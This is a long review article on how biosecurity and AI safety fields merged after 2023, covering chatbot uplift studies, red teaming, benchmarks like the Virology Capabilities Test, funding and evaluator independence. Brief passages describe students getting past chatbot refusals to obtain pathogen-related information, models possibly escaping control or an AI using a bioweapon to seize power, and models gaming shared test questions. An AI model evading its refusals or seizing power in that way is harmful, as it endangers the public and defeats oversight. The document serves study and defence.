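# The Convergence of Biosecurity and AI Safety Institutions since 2023

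## Two fields before 2023 and what brought them together

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through human misuse or because the systems act against human intentions. Before 2023 each field had its own specialists, its own institutions and, for the most part, its own audience in government. Since then their people, organisations, evidence and policy proposals have increasingly overlapped. People working in this overlap use the shorthand AIxBio for questions where AI and the life sciences meet.

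### Biosecurity before the merger

Some definitions of biosecurity are wider. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies, also includes natural outbreaks and threats to animals, plants and the environment. Under either definition, most of the field's work before 2023 had nothing to do with AI.

Biosecurity included laboratory oversight. In 2017 the US health department adopted the P3CO Framework, a policy under which officials review certain experiments on potential pandemic pathogens before the department funds them. Specialists kept pressing for more oversight. In October 2023 the Pandora Report (2023), a biodefence newsletter, announced an article by Gregory Koblentz and Rocco Casagrande on strengthening it. Casagrande, a biochemist, was by then also testing chatbots for the AI company Anthropic.

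Treaty work centred on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection body to check that states comply. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, lists agents whose sale its members control. Few insiders thought these measures were enough. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, specialists from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, recall finding in a 2021 exercise they ran that the international system was not ready to govern dual-use research, which can serve harm as well as good.

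Pandemic preparedness took up much of the rest. Inglesby (2023), in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, said that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which he directs, had spent 25 years working to protect people from epidemics and disasters. In 2020 the center founded a steering committee on Capitol Hill that held more than 20 sessions for congressional offices in three years.

Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. Synthesis screening means checking those orders, and the customers who place them, before the DNA is made. In 2023, US law did not require screening. Sandbrink (2023) noted in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that industry leaders screened voluntarily and were asking for a regulatory baseline.

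### AI safety before the merger

AI safety grew out of a different central problem, alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend. The gravest scenario it considered was loss of control, in which a capable system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct it. The field also covered misuse by people, with biology as one example alongside cyberattacks and propaganda.

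Amodei (2023) described AI safety methods to senators in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. His company, Anthropic, trains its models to follow a set of explicit principles, studies why they behave as they do (interpretability) and attacks them before release to uncover bad behaviour (red teaming). The field needed outsiders for red teaming because a tester who cannot tell a correct answer about virology from a plausible wrong one cannot judge whether a model is dangerous in that area. Before 2023, AI companies had little reason to employ people who could tell the difference.

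### Two kinds of model, and the meaning of uplift

Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, coined the term "biological design tool" and distinguished these tools from general-purpose models, a distinction that most later writing uses. General-purpose models, such as chatbots and agents, handle many tasks, including biology. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and help users predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Chatbots may increase the number of people able to cause harm by explaining specialist knowledge to non-specialists, while design tools may make the worst possible harm more severe by letting skilled people make things not found in nature.

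Sandbrink set out the combinations of language models and design tools in a two-by-two grid. With neither kind of tool, only a few actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone give more people access to existing capabilities, and design tools alone increase what experts can do. With both, more people gain access to those greater capabilities. The AI risks that Inglesby ranked as gravest divide in roughly the same way, into the return of viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and the creation of new biological constructs that could start a pandemic.

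The grid describes what might happen without safeguards, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". The design tools of 2023 could make proteins with relatively simple, single functions. The line between the two classes is also not firm, since Sandbrink already expected people to operate design tools through chatbots. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

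Whether a chatbot widens access depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve towards a biological task with an AI model than with other tools, such as a web search. A chatbot that correctly recites a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook, so a test of the chatbot's answers alone cannot measure uplift. Sandbrink thought it was an open question whether the models of 2023 taught dual-use topics better than a search engine, but gave reasons why they or their successors might. Such models can combine many sources, explain a topic at a beginner's level and point out things that the user did not know to ask about.

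### From intent to outbreak

A deliberate attack has to pass through several steps, and different policies act on different ones.

| Step | What it involves | What can stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person, group or state wants to cause harm | Treaties, deterrence, policing |
| Information | Knowing what to make and what the work demands | Care over publishing sensitive research; safeguards in AI models |
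| Materials | Obtaining an agent, or the DNA to build one | Synthesis screening, export controls, laboratory security |
| Skill | Doing the laboratory work and fixing what goes wrong | Mostly the difficulty of the work itself |
| Production | Making enough, in a usable form | Laboratory oversight, checks by contract laboratories |
| Release | Exposing people to the agent | Intelligence and physical security |
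| Response | Detecting the outbreak and containing it | Surveillance, protective equipment, clean indoor air, rapid vaccines |

An accident involves no intent and starts partway along the chain. The measures in the last row are general defences that work regardless of the pathogen or whether AI was involved.

The chance that an attack succeeds is roughly the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Extensive help with information therefore changes little if the attacker is almost certain to fail at the step that requires skill, but it changes a lot if skill was never the obstacle. Much of the disagreement about AI and biology is over how much a lack of skill limits attackers.

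The sceptics' case rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people do not write down. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the weapons scholar argues that policymakers still underestimate how hard the steps are. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives her some support, because its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and still failed at a laboratory task for which he had the written protocols. Sandbrink used the same case to argue the other way, since an AI assistant might have helped the scientist find the fault. He granted that a chatbot cannot teach hands-on skills such as pipetting. But some tacit knowledge consists of small, unpublished adjustments, and some is spread across specialists who would otherwise have to work together. Sandbrink expected AI to weaken both barriers. He also argued that more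 people may try the work if it merely looks easier.

### The White House briefing

The idea that AI might affect biosecurity predates 2023. Representative Anna Eshoo urged White House officials to address the issue in October 2022. In 2023, the idea gained a handful of demonstrations and an audience in Washington.

The most theatrical briefing came that spring, in April according to Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*. Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector and the executive chair of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, brought a small black box to brief officials in the building next to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the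 recipe.

Accounts differ on which chatbot was used. In *Biological weapons from AI?*, a chemist's blog post, Chemjobber (2024) quotes a longer passage from the Bloomberg article. In that passage, Anthropic's Claude suggests the pathogen, and Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), buys the synthetic DNA. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times article, Dance reports that Esvelt put the questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

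On either account, the box covered only two of the steps, information and materials. Nothing in the tubes was infectious without skilled laboratory work, which nobody at the briefing did. The two men behind it were also among the world's leading experts, so their success tells us little about what a novice could do. Chemjobber scornfully said that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, and that libraries would serve a would-be attacker better than ChatGPT. The first criticism seems unfair, since screening exists to guard the step of buying DNA. The second raises a fair question about uplift, and the box could not show whether ChatGPT would help an attacker more than a library would.

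*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023, describes how his firm red-teamed Anthropic's models at the company's request. The project was part of work with AI developers that the firm had begun that February. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a weapon and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Versions used as stand-ins for models from several months to a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that his team would probably have judged the risk low if it had run the tests a year earlier.

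That is evidence of a trend in what models knew but, as Casagrande acknowledged, not of uplift. In a small trial with the research organisation RAND, teams with a model planned the operational side of an imaginary attack better than teams with only the internet, but did no better on the science. Nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to settle whether models provided uplift.

### The MIT classroom exercise

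Esvelt was also responsible for the other well-known demonstration. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an MIT class exercise that tested whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and could use several chatbots, including GPT-4, Bing and Bard.

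By the end, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses, outlined how laboratories make viruses from synthetic DNA, and mentioned that some DNA companies don't screen their orders and that outside laboratories can be hired. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but the students got past the refusals, and one group met none. These results showed that the safeguards at the time were seriously inadequate, a finding that didn't require a control group.

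The exercise was a weak test of uplift. No comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine, and the students could use search engines on their own devices. They had also already heard experts lecture on biological risk, and none of them entered a laboratory. The paper calls the exercise qualitative, without detailed records or repeated prompts, and says that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". It rates none of the four viruses as especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and the chatbots missed a technical requirement for one of them. The abstract nonetheless concludes that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. An hour in a classroom could not support that prediction by itself.

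The remedies matter more for what came later because they span both fields. Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. They also wanted developers to exclude the most dangerous publications from training data, which they estimated made up less than 1% of the biomedical literature. Finally, they called for every DNA provider to screen orders, a longstanding biosecurity demand that was now also supported by an argument about AI.

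### Amodei before the Senate

On July 25, 2023, Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether its systems could fill in the harder steps of biological misuse, which require knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. He said current systems could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He added that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported worry among senators of both parties.

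Amodei gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings on the rest. That is a defensible way to handle hazardous information, but it left the public without data to check the claims of a company that sells the model. His forecast relied on the general pace of AI progress. Casagrande's comparison of older and newer models later gave it some support, but this was only partly independent. The timing makes it very likely that the study Amodei described included Gryphon's red teaming. Later evidence partly supports his forecast about knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models improved novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer, often to expert level or beyond.

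The testimony also contains the clearest early statement of why an AI safety company would put biology first. Amodei sorted risks by when he expected them: bias and misinformation now, large-scale misuse of science in two to three years, and loss of control later. He thought the last risk was real but too abstract for legislators to grasp, and suggested preparing for such risks by addressing nearer dangers "that serve as practice for them". His proposed testing regime would accordingly give top priority to national security risks such as misuse of biology, but could also measure whether autonomous systems were able to escape control.

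### The first requests for comment

Federal agencies were meanwhile asking the public what to do about AI, but biology was not a prominent concern. In April, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, issued its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which sought views on audits and assessments that would show AI systems to be legal, effective, ethical and safe. It received roughly 1,447 replies (NTIA, 2023). The White House science office, OSTP, followed in May with its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose 29 questions covered topics from greenhouse gases to public services. None mentions biology, and the closest is question 7, on national security risks.

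In July, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, filed a comment with the White House titled *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023). It began with benefits such as earlier detection of epidemics and faster development of vaccines. It then adopted Sandbrink's two classes and proposed a remedy for each: tests of language models before release, ideally led or supported by government, and user authentication for the narrow set of design tools that carry high risk. For evidence, it relied on the one-hour MIT classroom exercise, then only weeks old, and reported its result without mentioning that the exercise had no control group.

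The established biosecurity centres mostly became involved later. SecureBio, a nonprofit affiliated with Esvelt's research group, wrote to the government's standards institute only after October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which tied federal research money to the use of screened DNA. The earliest of its own AI work that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists on its *AIxBio* page is Inglesby's Senate testimony, given nine days after the order.

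## How biosecurity organisations and specialists moved into AI work

Red teaming a model for biological risks takes "intensive investments of time and subject matter expertise", as Anthropic wrote in 2023 in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Biosecurity organisations could offer that expertise, and over the next three years several of them added AI programmes. Some sought out the work, while others responded to requests or available funding.

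### Convening and advising

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, and its biological programme was among the first to take up AI. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, October 2023) drew on interviews with more than 30 specialists and recommended an international forum where AI developers and biosecurity experts would work out safeguards together. Google DeepMind staff commented on the draft. Fidelity Charitable funded the work, but it distributes other people's donations, so its name does not identify the original donor. The report was launched on the margins of the UK's AI Safety Summit, whose discussion paper cited it.

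NTI then set up the AIxBio Global Forum. It held a scoping meeting on January 11, 2024, and a first full meeting online that April, with more than 25 participants, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page now lists members from China, India, Nigeria and Jordan, as well as from Google DeepMind and RAND. One working group deals with biological design tools and another with risk assessment and evaluations. Teran, in *Risky Business*, counted more than 50 experts across the two groups' autumn meetings. NTI has since started a third group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to compare how testers in China, the EU, the UK and the US measure models' biological abilities and to agree on the minimum they should report.

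The forum has brought AI researchers and biosecurity specialists together. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in 2025, as did the biosecurity specialists Inglesby and Esvelt. But the forum's output consists of statements, horizon scans and voluntary guidance, which participating developers are free to ignore.

The Global Risk Program at the Federation of American Scientists covers nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and asteroid collisions. In June 2025 it brought together more than 50 experts in Washington, including staff from two congressional offices, to discuss AI and biology. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, paid for both the event and the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The institute's lead on AI and national security also wrote one of the three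 papers that participants received beforehand. The funder therefore helped frame the discussion, although biosecurity specialists already favoured the policy options it produced, such as measuring uplift and strengthening synthesis screening.

Government demand explains more of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's move into AI. After Inglesby's Senate testimony in November 2023, the center held a meeting on AI and biotechnology and began answering federal requests for comment. Of the 13 policy documents on AI that it lists up to October 2025, nine respond to a federal request, draft or interim report. Its own research papers followed. Those from 2024 and 2025 set out which biological capabilities evaluators should test for first, and several from 2026 cover how to govern the biological data used to train AI.

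The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, had a biosecurity unit that advised the UK government on extreme biological risks, and it now employs people to work specifically on AI and biology. In 2025 it published an index with RAND that rates AI-enabled biological tools by their capabilities, accessibility and maturity, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter in which biosecurity organisations report their own news. RAND came to the subject from defence research. Its researchers red-teamed chatbots to see whether they would help with biological attacks, and by 2026 its centre on AI and security was among the better-known groups doing biological evaluations.

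The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) probably changed least. This Geneva nonprofit develops standards and tools for synthesis screening, and AI mainly added a new problem to that work. In 2025 it co-authored a paper which found that screening software could catch AI-designed proteins after patching. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund focused on pandemic risks, later supported IBBIS and another group in writing a standard for checking customers. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) records that the fund also paid for work on AI and biosecurity policy at Johns Hopkins, RAND and NTI.

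### SecureBio becomes a testing organisation

SecureBio, a nonprofit, has two main projects. One, formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, sequences genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs to detect new pathogens. The other is an AI team that builds tests of what models can do in biology and runs them for developers and governments. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the team tripled in size in 2025, but doesn't give the starting number. It also reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all cited the team's work in documents accompanying major releases.

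SecureBio's funding shows that several parts of the AI field now pay for biosecurity expertise. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists an early grant of $37,000 from the foundation's AI risk programme, although the foundation had a separate biosecurity programme. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later made a multi-year grant. The AI Safety Fund also supported SecureBio's evaluations of AI agents. The fund's awards appear in the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI developers set up.

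Government contracts came next. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, commissioned a benchmark of biology problems hard enough to detect abilities beyond those of human experts. Then, in February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations as part of a consortium led by the AI safety group FAR.AI. SecureBio also licenses tests to several developers, which provides more durable income than one-off projects.

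By then SecureBio was helping developers build safeguards as well as evaluating models. Mueller and Donoughe say that it gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data, and that these went directly into the design of several frontier models. A biosecurity group can hardly expect that much influence from commenting on a draft federal guideline. But the team may end up assessing models whose safeguards it helped to build. Financial auditors treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence even when nobody behaves badly, and the same concern applies here.

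### Funders who cover both fields

Coefficient Giving now puts AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking under the same leader. Its 2026 publication *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the following totals.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

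This funder's biosecurity funding has grown at least fivefold in two years, despite the AI boom. AI still received five to six times as much in both 2024 and 2025. The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a forecast for the full year and the other is a total for part of it. The figures also don't show how much of the biosecurity money went to projects about AI.

AI developers now fund biosecurity work themselves. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI led a $15 million investment round in Red Queen Bio, a month after backing Valthos, a biosecurity software company. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme in which OpenAI pays for selected groups to use its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for defensive work such as early detection and screening. OpenAI therefore sells the technology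 and also chooses which defences against its misuse to support first.

### The people who moved

Anjali Gopal is one of the specialists who moved from biosecurity to an AI company. She has a doctorate in bioengineering and worked on decontaminating protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, then on detecting new pathogens in wastewater. Her Geneva Centre for Security Policy profile, *Ms Anjali Gopal*, describes her as a research scientist at MIT and an alumna of the biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins. In 2025 she signed NTI's statement as an employee of Anthropic.

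Richard Moulange was senior AI policy manager at CLTR, a think tank, when he recorded a podcast with Robert Wiblin on January 16, 2026. By the time the episode appeared, he was on secondment to the UK government. Nicole Wheeler was a fellow at the University of Birmingham when she co-wrote the 2023 NTI report. Two years later, NTI listed her at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder that is separate from the AI institutes but works on related issues.

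Some people have moved from AI into biosecurity. Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Yo Shavit, who worked there on national security policy, left the company for the OpenAI Foundation. There they took part in the discussions that led to a large grant for SecureBio's pathogen detection.

These anecdotes don't show how many specialists have moved or whether more went into AI than came back, and neither do the available counts. Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues compiled a volunteer list of biosecurity organisations, last substantially updated in December 2023, but it gives little information about careers. Staff numbers are also incomplete. The vice president NTI sought for its biological programme in October 2025 would supervise nine people, and CLTR announced three senior biosecurity hires in July 2026.

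Job advertisements show at least that AI companies want biosecurity specialists. Anthropic advertised for a *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In 2025, OpenAI sought a lead researcher on chemical and biological risk, and in 2026, Google DeepMind sought a lead for modelling CBRN threats.

Pay is one attraction. A job-board copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advertisement for the same biosecurity team gives a range of $280,000 to $425,000 a year. Most nonprofits would struggle to match that, and Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for staff. But the role calls for strong software engineering, machine learning or computational biology skills, and only "some understanding" of molecular biology or a related field, so an expert on the Biological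 Weapons Convention probably couldn't get it.

Access to new models also draws specialists to AI companies. Developers hold the newest models for weeks or months before anyone outside can use them, and an outside evaluator has to ask for a copy, usually for a limited time. An employee can keep testing while the model is still changing and can argue for a safeguard before release. Moulange's list of the best places to work reflects this pull. He named SecureBio, RAND, CLTR, the British and American AI institutes, and the safety teams of AI companies, all of which offer work on AI.

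A programme of nine or ten people can lose its only member who understands both virology and machine learning when one person leaves. The public debate may also lose a critic, since people with access to unreleased models usually have to keep quiet about them. But a former colleague inside a company or ministry is a useful contact, and someone on secondment may return better informed. CLTR's recent hires suggest that a well-supported group can keep growing despite a departure, though smaller groups may find it harder. Moulange told Wiblin that a shortage of people was a large part of the bottleneck for new defensive technologies, and he knew very few who were founding companies in the area.

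### Fellowships and field-building

Training programmes now bring newcomers directly into work that combines AI and biosecurity. Several groups that had trained AI safety researchers added biosecurity tracks. MATS, a research mentoring programme best known for AI alignment, opened one for autumn 2026. Its organisers explained that AI was bringing on capabilities that "the existing biosecurity stack was not built to absorb" (quoted in Tessa and Anemone, 2026, *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*). In the UK, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub runs an AIxBio stream within the ERA fellowship, and CBAI, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers an AI and biosecurity fellowship.

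The MATS track lasts ten weeks. Pivotal Research's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in London lasts nine, with a stipend of up to £8,000 and mentors from SecureBio, Coefficient Giving and elsewhere. These programmes can teach a machine learning graduate enough biology to choose a project, or introduce a biologist to model evaluation, but they are too short to train a virologist. Laboratories and universities still have to provide the bench experience that makes a tester valuable.

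The new programmes have also tended to focus on AI. Abbey, who works on field-building at Coefficient Giving, wrote that there were a handful of AIxBio programmes but little training material on general defences, an area where her colleagues wanted more people to work. She thought biosecurity was probably now neglected relative to AI safety and invited groups to apply for funding to correct this. Pivotal's fellowship emphasises biodefence, which suggests that some groups responded.

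### Which way should people move?

In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025), then at the funder that became Coefficient Giving, argued more bluntly that many generalists in AI safety and policy should switch to biosecurity. She meant people who are good at operations, research, writing and getting organisations to function. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe at roughly 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology, but still favoured the move because fewer people worked on biology and the useful tasks were more straightforward, such as stockpiling protective equipment and building pathogen detectors. She thought it was often hard to know whether work in AI policy was doing any good.

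Cotra's ranges allow for AI being between about seven and thirty times as dangerous as biological threats. A person who switches from AI to biosecurity must then expect to remove a share of the biological risk that many times larger than the share of AI risk they would otherwise have removed, if the switch is to reduce total risk by at least as much. That could well be true in a field with few workers and obvious gaps. But the comparison depends heavily on her estimates, and she took the biological one largely from her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the funder's biosecurity work.

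Several replies questioned those estimates. One commenter, elifland, asked whether the biological figure included catastrophes that AI helps to cause. Cotra guessed that it covered people misusing AI but left out an AI system using a bioweapon to seize power, which would mean her comparison missed some of the benefit of better biodefence. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that there was little evidence for any existential risk from biology. Snyder-Beattie answered with the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror images of normal biological molecules and that immune systems might fail to recognise. This is a concrete mechanism, but nobody has built such an organism, and the example does not establish a probability of 1 to 3%.

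Others have concluded that biosecurity specialists can now do the most good by working on AI. Sentinel Bio made safeguards for biological AI models one of its priorities, and the MATS organisers cited the speed of AI progress to justify their track. If models are about to give many more people dangerous abilities, a virologist who helps a developer prevent this may stop attacks that no stockpile could fully contain. The employers Moulange recommends all work on AI, but he told Wiblin that model safeguards probably won't hold up in the long run and that defensive technology is the most robust and least explored option.

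The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Cotra was telling generalists that they needed a background in biology less than they might suppose. AI developers have plenty of capable generalists but need specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer. An operations manager may well do more good at a company making respirators, while an experienced virologist does more at an organisation that tests AI models. It is harder to say where specialists who could do either job would do more good, and they may choose AI work for its higher pay and greater prestige before anyone has compared the benefits.

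### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

A developer can pay an evaluator and can also refuse it access to the next model, which gives the evaluator two reasons to be lenient. An evaluator that writes a blunt report may lose its next contract, and its staff can understand this without being threatened.

SecureBio has published rules to limit the problem. It sometimes asks a company to cover the costs of an assessment, always discloses whether it took money, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and publishes its own report where disclosure is safe. Companies see the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio keeps some test questions private so that it can tell if a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

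A larger conflict of interest arose in 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million. The foundation is legally separate from the company, but it owns about a quarter of it and the two boards are nearly identical. SecureBio says in *Building a three day early warning* that the money may go only to its Detection division and that the AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. There is also some evidence that the AI team is independent in practice, since it criticised the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a published assessment while the grant was still under discussion.

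One critical report is encouraging, but the tone could still soften gradually over many assessments. The rules also deal better with money than with access, because SecureBio can decline a payment but cannot make a company hand over a model early enough, for long enough, or with the safety filters switched off. It promises to tell readers when its access was inadequate, which helps them give less weight to a reassuring result, but the missing test still won't have been done. Government contracts reduce the dependence on developers' money, but companies will still control who gets access unless the law requires them to admit evaluators.

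Some critics think this kind of independence would still leave the main problem unsolved. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer worried about extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluation organisations consistently avoid mentioning that danger. Its main examples are general AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and the criticism applies less well to biosecurity groups, which were founded to prevent biological catastrophe. Even so, an evaluator that reports only on the questions in its tests leaves others to say whether the company should be building the model at all. Biosecurity groups that now have contracts with AI developers will have more to lose by speaking about this than they did before.

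## Testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Evaluators look for uplift in four ways: they give a model sets of questions, have specialists interrogate it, compare the plans people write with and without it, and compare what people can do in a laboratory with and without it. Each test is closer to a real attack than the one before and costs more to run. So far, the question sets have produced the most alarming results and the laboratory studies the least alarming.

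### Question sets

Running a benchmark takes only a model and a set of questions with an answer key. A developer can do it in hours and repeat it for every new version. The score is the share of questions the model gets right, usually compared with that of human experts.

The best-known test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025. Its 322 questions ask about practical laboratory problems, and many include images. In the hardest version, each question lists several statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the virologists (METR, 2026).

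The test has become less informative as models have improved. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 55%, and Anthropic did not consider such differences meaningful. Once every new model beats the experts, the test no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a safer one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models had come close to a perfect score on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests that developers use for biological risk.

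Some newer tests give a model software and a task with many steps. Anthropic has two that ask an AI agent to design the whole process of obtaining a virus, and it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that agents could begin using biological design tools, so a user might not have to learn to operate them. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

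Long tasks are harder to mark than multiple-choice questions. Anthropic plans to drop one automated design test because the grader may reject workable designs and pass unworkable ones. No automated test involves a user, so a high score shows only that the knowledge is in the model. A novice still has to ask for it, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work.

### Expert red teaming

In expert red teaming, specialists spend days questioning a model, usually a version the developer has trained not to refuse, and then judge how much it would help an attacker. Before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, staff from the consultancy Deloitte tested it this way for three days. Anthropic reports that they found the model substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

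By 2026 Anthropic was asking its experts to score models from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 means it offers information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers the kind of rare insight a world-leading expert could. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Individual judgements vary widely. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

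A model may also look more useful to an expert than it would be to anyone else. Anthropic's red teamers found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Some mistakes were large, such as quantities off by a factor of ten or doses that turned out to be guesses. Scientists on Anthropic's staff said they had to draw on their training to phrase questions that got useful answers.

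Another exercise tested whether a model could replace a specialist. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and one team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' lack of expertise, but there were only five teams, and none worked without the model.

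These methods address skilled attackers better than question sets do, and Anthropic's judgements about such attackers have become less reassuring. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic based this judgement on several kinds of evidence, which outsiders cannot easily check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the later Mythos 5.1 assessment, urged the company to run more tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

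### Trials of written plans

A controlled trial can measure uplift directly because it has a comparison group. Researchers recruit participants, give some a model and the rest only the internet, and ask everyone to write a plan for an imaginary attack. Specialists then grade the plans, and the difference in grades between the groups is an estimate of how much the model helps.

RAND and OpenAI published early trials in January 2024. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and sometimes refused to answer, so the trial is weak evidence of what a determined user could do with an unrestricted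 model.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to test a research version of GPT-4 that answered sensitive questions. The model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, but the experts gained more on both measures, which does not fit the common assumption that AI mostly helps novices.

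Few developers followed with trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven companies, with running one, evidently leaving out OpenAI's earlier study. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 produced the widely quoted figure of 2.53-fold uplift. In trials Anthropic published in April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully viable.

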